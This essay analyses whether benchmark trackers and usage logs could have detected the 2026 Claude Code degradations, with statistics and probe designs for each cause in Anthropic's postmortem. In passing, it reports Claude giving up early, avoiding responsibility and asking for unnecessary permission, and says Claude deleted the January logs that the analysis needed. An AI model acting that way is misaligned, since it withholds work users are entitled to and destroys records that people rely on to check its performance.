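In late January 2026, Marginlab's tracker showed that Opus 4.5's score had fallen about four points over the past month from a baseline of 58%, a statistically significant drop. A Hacker News post about it drew hundreds of comments, many about the statistics.

One commenter objected that the tracker seemed to allow for chance error in the new score but not in the baseline. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. With 655 runs, about thirteen days' worth, a fall from 58% to 54% is 2.1 standard errors if the baseline is exact, just above the usual limit of 1.96. If the baseline also rests on 655 runs, the fall is only 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

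The charts began on 8 January, so Marginlab had charted at most about 1,100 runs by the time of the alarm. Even with 1,100 runs in each period, the fall would be only 1.9 standard errors. Other commenters asked how Marginlab had chosen its baseline, and whether the first days on the chart had been unusually good.

The simple formula may overstate the standard error if the 50 tasks are the same every day. With a third less variance, as in Miller's example, the fall would be 1.8 standard errors with 655 runs per period and 2.3 with 1,100. But an overloaded server could have added noise that neither calculation includes. The alarm was reasonable grounds for suspicion, but not much more.

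Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team confirmed in the discussion that a problem with the harness had appeared on 26 January, and that Anthropic had rolled the change back on 28 January. He did not say what the problem was. He also wrote that Anthropic ran tests for degradation and had since added some to catch this fault.

A fault that lasted two days can't explain most of a month's decline. To lower the average of 655 task runs by four points, it would have had to cause about 26 extra failures. It could have affected at most three days of testing, or 150 task runs, so the score on those days would have had to fall from 58% to about 41%, or to 32% if it affected only two days. Either score would have been well below the daily threshold, but a commenter who looked at the charts noted that the margins of error almost always included the baseline.

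The tracker therefore raised an alarm in the same week as a confirmed fault, but it probably did not detect that fault. With two days of runs and an exact baseline, the suite would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting the fault only if the pass rate fell by about 14 points. Even then, the alarm would not have been early, because Anthropic had already rolled the change back when the discussion began.

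### Lower reasoning effort

Anthropic described the three later changes in the April 2026 postmortem in which it said its API was not at fault. The first change was to reasoning effort, a setting that determines how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with the effort set to high, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

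This degradation was only partly silent. According to VentureBeat, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, pointed out that Anthropic had announced the new default in the changelog and in a message users saw when they opened the program. In Anthropic's own tests, the new default had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. The company later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, so the change affected a large share of Claude Code's traffic.

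Anthropic did not publish how far the scores fell. Marginlab could have completed about 1,700 runs between 4 March and 7 April. It had at most about a month of earlier scores for Opus 4.6, or about 1,400 runs. With samples of that size, the suite could reliably detect a fall of about five points, but only by the end of the period. After the first week, it could reliably detect only a fall of more than eight points. A "slightly" less intelligent model's scores probably fell by less than that on most coding tasks.

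The amount of thinking would have been a much more sensitive measure. Marginlab already recorded output tokens, which include reasoning tokens. Suppose that the standard deviation of tokens per task normally equals the mean, and that medium effort lowered the mean by 30%. About 130 runs per period, or less than three days of testing, would then be enough to detect the change. An alarm would not have shown that the answers had become worse, because reaching the same result with less thinking is an improvement. But it would have given Marginlab a reason to examine the pass rate more closely.

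Recording the effort setting would have been even simpler. A suite that saves the active setting with every run can report any change on the first day, without statistics. Its designers could have thought of this probe in advance, because users could see the setting and change it with a command.

However, a fixed suite could have missed the fault if it set the effort to high at the start of every run to keep conditions constant. It would then have tested a version of Claude Code that most users no longer had. A suite has to leave the default settings alone and record them to monitor the product, but fix them to monitor the model. A suite that did both would have shown a decline only in the runs with default settings, which would have pointed to the cause.

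The end date may also have differed between customers. According to VentureBeat, the changelog for 7 April listed the return to high effort for API, cloud reseller, Team and Enterprise customers, but not for individual subscriptions such as Marginlab's. Anthropic's postmortem gives the same date without distinguishing between customers. A suite that recorded its own settings would have shown when the change reached its account.

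### Reasoning deleted after an idle hour

The second change caused a fault that Marginlab's suite could not have detected with any number of runs. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit, but it takes up tokens. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. By then, the servers would no longer have the conversation cached, so shortening it made the session cheaper to resume.

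The deletion was supposed to happen once, when the user came back, but a bug repeated it on every later turn until the session ended, each time leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from its current task. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Willison (2026) singled out this bug from the three problems in the postmortem.

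A benchmark task normally starts in a new session and runs without a break, so Marginlab's tasks would not have triggered the fault unless one happened to sit idle for an hour. The suite used the right product and model but failed the second condition because none of its prompts could elicit the fault.

A suitable probe needs a script with a pause. It also has to distinguish the bug from the intended deletion, so it can't simply ask about something from before the pause. One possible script works like this:

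1. Start a session with a short coding task, then leave it idle for 65 minutes.
2. Ask Claude to compare several ways of fixing a bug and choose one, but to reply only "done".
3. Give it two small unrelated tasks.
4. Ask which fix it chose in step 2, and check the answer against the saved record of its reasoning.

The reasoning from step 2 should still be in the conversation at step 4, but the bug removes it, so Claude has to guess the choice or work it out again. The tester should also run the same script without the pause. If 90% of the uninterrupted sessions passed but only 30% of the interrupted ones, running fifteen of each would detect the difference about nine times in ten. The sessions can all pause at the same time, so the whole test takes little more than an hour. If the provider hides the reasoning, the tester needs another record of the choice or a task in which only one of the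 fixes is correct.

The fault also had a sign that didn't depend on Claude's answers. Deleting reasoning changed the conversation each time, so the servers could not reuse their cache on the next request. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A program could have used Claude Code's logs to check how many tokens came from the cache on each turn. One miss is normal in a session that has just resumed, but several in a row within a few minutes are not. VentureBeat describes a user who analysed nearly 120,000 requests from his logs to study a separate change in how long the cache lasted.

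Even the right script might have missed the bug. Anthropic wrote that an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, the kind Marginlab tests. If the bug appeared in only three sessions out of ten, the pass rate after a pause would have been 72% instead of 30%, and detecting the drop from 90% would have taken about 70 sessions of each kind. If the display change applied to whole accounts, the result would have depended on the tester's account.

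Designers could have thought of testing an idle session, because programmers leave sessions open during lunch or overnight and software often fails when it resumes after a pause. But this would have been an unusual choice for a public tracker, because the test takes over an hour and its result doesn't fit on a leaderboard of coding ability. Anthropic had more reason to write such a test, since it was changing this part of the program. The change had passed code reviews, automatic tests and everyday use by employees, and the company then needed more than a week to find the cause of the degradation.

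Reading the code was a useful alternative to probing the product. After the incident, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. An outsider could not easily have found the bug this way, because part of the problem was in how Claude Code interacted with Anthropic's servers.

A nightly scripted session could have raised an alarm by 27 March, two weeks before the fix, if the tester's account had the bug.

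### A word limit in the system prompt

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write long answers, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations in which it removed individual lines of the prompt. In one of them, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

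If the 3% means percentage points, and Claude Code normally passed 56% of Marginlab's tasks, detecting the fall would have taken about 4,300 runs per period by the standard formula. At 50 runs a day, that is 86 days, but the instruction was in use for only four. If the 3% means 3% of the score, the pass rate would have fallen by 1.7 points, and detecting that would have taken about 13,700 runs per period. Even if the baseline had been known exactly, the suite would have had only about a 14% chance of detecting a three-point fall with the 200 runs possible in four days.

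The fault began on the day Opus 4.7 was released, so its effect on coding ability was also hard to separate from the change of model. Marginlab always tests the newest model, so its baseline for Opus 4.6 would have been useless from that day, and there was no baseline for Opus 4.7 without the instruction.

Results reported by a vendor suggest that the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would easily have hidden a three-point loss on a chart. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, gives a typical pass rate on SWE-Bench-Pro of about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7 over the first two weeks after each release. Brown attributes the whole 11-point increase to the new model, but Claude Code's higher default effort for Opus 4.7 may have contributed.

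A suite that kept running Opus 4.6 after 16 April would have avoided this problem. It would still have needed far too many runs to detect the decline in coding ability, but it could have measured the length of the answers. For example, it could have included a request for Claude Code to explain how a small program works. If the final answers had usually been 300 words long and suddenly stayed below 100, a handful of runs would have been enough to detect the change.

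As with reasoning effort, this would have shown a change but not necessarily a degradation, since many users would have liked shorter answers. To show that important information was missing, the scorer would have needed a list of points that a good explanation has to include. A designer could have foreseen the need for both probes, because completeness had been the main complaint about GPT-4 in late 2023 and developers often adjust how much a model writes.

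Testers could also have compared the system prompt from one release to the next. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends the prompt to Anthropic with each request, so a tester can record it. A comparison would have revealed the new instruction on the first day. It would not have shown whether the instruction did any harm, but the tester would have known which line to remove in a second set of runs to find out.

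Sample size need not have been an obstacle for Anthropic. Before the release, it could have run 4,300 tasks with the instruction and 4,300 without it, all on the same model. At $2 to $3 per task, this would have cost an outside customer $17,000 to $26,000, and Anthropic doesn't pay its own API prices. Its first set of evaluations was probably too narrow, because a broader set revealed the decline. Anthropic has since promised to run many evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, to introduce risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

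### What the trackers showed in March and April

On 6 April, StanAngeloff noted in the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the status of Marginlab's tracker was "Nominal", meaning that it showed no significant decline. On that day, the effort setting was still at medium, and the bug in idle sessions was still active. No series of the tracker's daily scores from March and April has been found.

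The missing alarm is some evidence of how large the decline was. By 6 April, every run from the previous four weeks had used medium effort. If the status covered those four weeks and Marginlab compared them with scores from before 4 March, the pass rate had fallen by less than 2.3 points. In that case, allowing for chance, the true fall on these tasks was probably less than about five points. This fits Anthropic's description of a slight loss of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out a larger loss on longer or harder work. It provides no evidence about idle sessions.

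Some users suspected that the benchmark got better treatment than they did. Marginlab had been using a subscription, so it was not covered by one commenter's argument, in the same discussion, that Anthropic would have no financial reason to reduce thinking for a tracker that paid for each token. He also suggested that a provider could recognise the benchmark and give it full service. This is possible because the same tasks arrive every day, but the faults that Anthropic described are enough to explain why a suite of short, uninterrupted tasks detected nothing. To test for special treatment, someone could send the tasks from new accounts or reword them and see if the scores drop.

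Another benchmark produced a louder alarm, which was probably false. On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, taking it from second to tenth place. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from one answer.

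BridgeMind's comparison failed because the suite wasn't fixed. Also, if BridgeMind ran its second test on 12 April, none of the three problems in the postmortem could have caused a decline. By then, Anthropic had restored high effort and fixed the bug in idle sessions, and it had not yet added the word limit.

### Laurenzo's session logs

The most influential evidence that spring came from usage logs rather than a probe suite. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published on GitHub an analysis of her team's Claude Code logs. It covered 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) dates the data from January to March and credits Ben Vanik with the data analysis. According to ai-suka (2026), the sessions came from work on a compiler for AI programs, for which Laurenzo had been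 running more than 50 Claude Code sessions at once.

Most of the measures described how Claude worked rather than whether its code passed tests. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit before the decline, but from mid-February the ratio fell to 2.0. Rentier Digital also reports that the median length of Claude's reasoning fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March.

Laurenzo's team also used a script that intervened when Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. TechRadar reported that such cases rose from zero in early March to about ten a day afterwards. This looks like one of the faults that an undegraded model almost never shows, but the zero is a valid baseline only if the script was already running then and looking for the same phrases.

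The main problem was that the work had changed over those months. Chance mattered less, because there were almost seven thousand sessions. A programmer who moves from designing a new feature to making small corrections will see the model read fewer files per edit, even if the model stays the same. The team may also have changed its instructions or the number of sessions it ran in parallel. A fixed suite avoids this by repeating the same tasks, but Laurenzo's tasks were much closer to the long, difficult work users were complaining about.

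The baseline was also weak. Claude wrote the analysis and had earlier deleted the January logs. Only summary figures remained for the month Laurenzo regarded as normal, and nobody could check them against the original sessions.

Her analysis linked the decline to a change on 12 February, when Claude Code stopped displaying the model's reasoning. Cherny replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that this change hid the reasoning but did not reduce it. According to VentureBeat, he considered two other changes more likely causes. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 began using adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to think, and in early March the default effort fell to medium.

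Once the display change hid the full reasoning, users had to estimate its length from other data. Shihipar argued that changes to the summaries of Claude's reasoning had distorted some of these estimates. A probe that counts the characters of visible reasoning could likewise raise a false alarm when a display setting changes. Counting output tokens is safer, because providers include hidden reasoning in that count.

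Anthropic's postmortem three weeks later supported part of Laurenzo's account:

| Laurenzo's claim | What the postmortem says |
|---|---|
| Claude Code had become worse | Confirmed, with three causes |
| Less reasoning was to blame | Partly confirmed: lower default effort from 4 March, lost reasoning in some sessions from 26 March |
| The decline began in February | Not confirmed: the earliest of the three changes dates from March |
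| Hiding the reasoning marked the start | Not among the three causes |

The date in February remains unexplained. Adaptive thinking fits it better than any of the three confirmed changes, but Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking as a fault. Of the confirmed changes, the word limit came after Laurenzo's report, and the bug in idle sessions could have affected only the last few days of her data. A fixed suite could have helped to explain the date if it had run on Opus 4.6 before and after 9 February, but it would have had only a few days to establish a baseline because the model had come out that month.

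The two methods would work better together. A suite such as Marginlab's could save the log of every task and count how many files Claude reads before each edit. If the standard deviation of that count across tasks were about equal to its mean in each period, 18 runs per period, less than half a day's testing, would be enough to detect a fall from 6.6 to 2.0. The fall might be smaller on short benchmark tasks, but the suite would already have the data to measure it. Choosing this measure because it changed so much in Laurenzo's logs would be hindsight, but designers could have thought of it beforehand, since programmers are taught to read code before they change it.

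### Alarms since May 2026

Brown's article reports that the pass rate in Claude Code began to fall about a month after the release of Opus 4.7, and within a week had dropped from the earlier 65% to about 52%. He calls the difference statistically significant. He did not know the cause, and the article cites no confirmation from Anthropic. Brown sells a service that lets customers switch between models, so he has a commercial interest in showing that models drift.

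The strength of this evidence depends on whether 52% was the score for one day or the average for the week. Brown presents it as that day's score. With 50 tasks, a fall from 65% to 52% would be 1.9 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for significance, even if the baseline were known exactly. If the score had been 52% over a week, or 350 tasks, the fall would have been about five standard errors and almost certainly real. An ordinary suite could have detected a lasting decline of this size within days, but it could not have shown whether the cause was the model, the harness or an overloaded server.

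This kind of suite would not have caught the image bug in two GPT-6 models in September 2026. Marginlab also tracks OpenAI's Codex, but coding tasks made up of text and code would not have triggered the bug. At 50 tasks a day, the suite would also have completed at most about 150 runs before the fix.

On 8 November 2026, AI Stupid Level, a broader tracker, showed no current decline in any of the 25 models on its 24-hour boards. Its *AI drift detection* (2026) describes 75 detectors, one for each model on each of three test suites. They use the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up small deviations over time, much like a cumulative-sum chart. None had raised an alarm on the current version of the tests. But a detector needs ten days of scores before it starts working, and it reacts only to a sustained fall. A fault as brief as January's in Claude Code, or a word limit that lasts four days, could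 begin and end without triggering an alarm.
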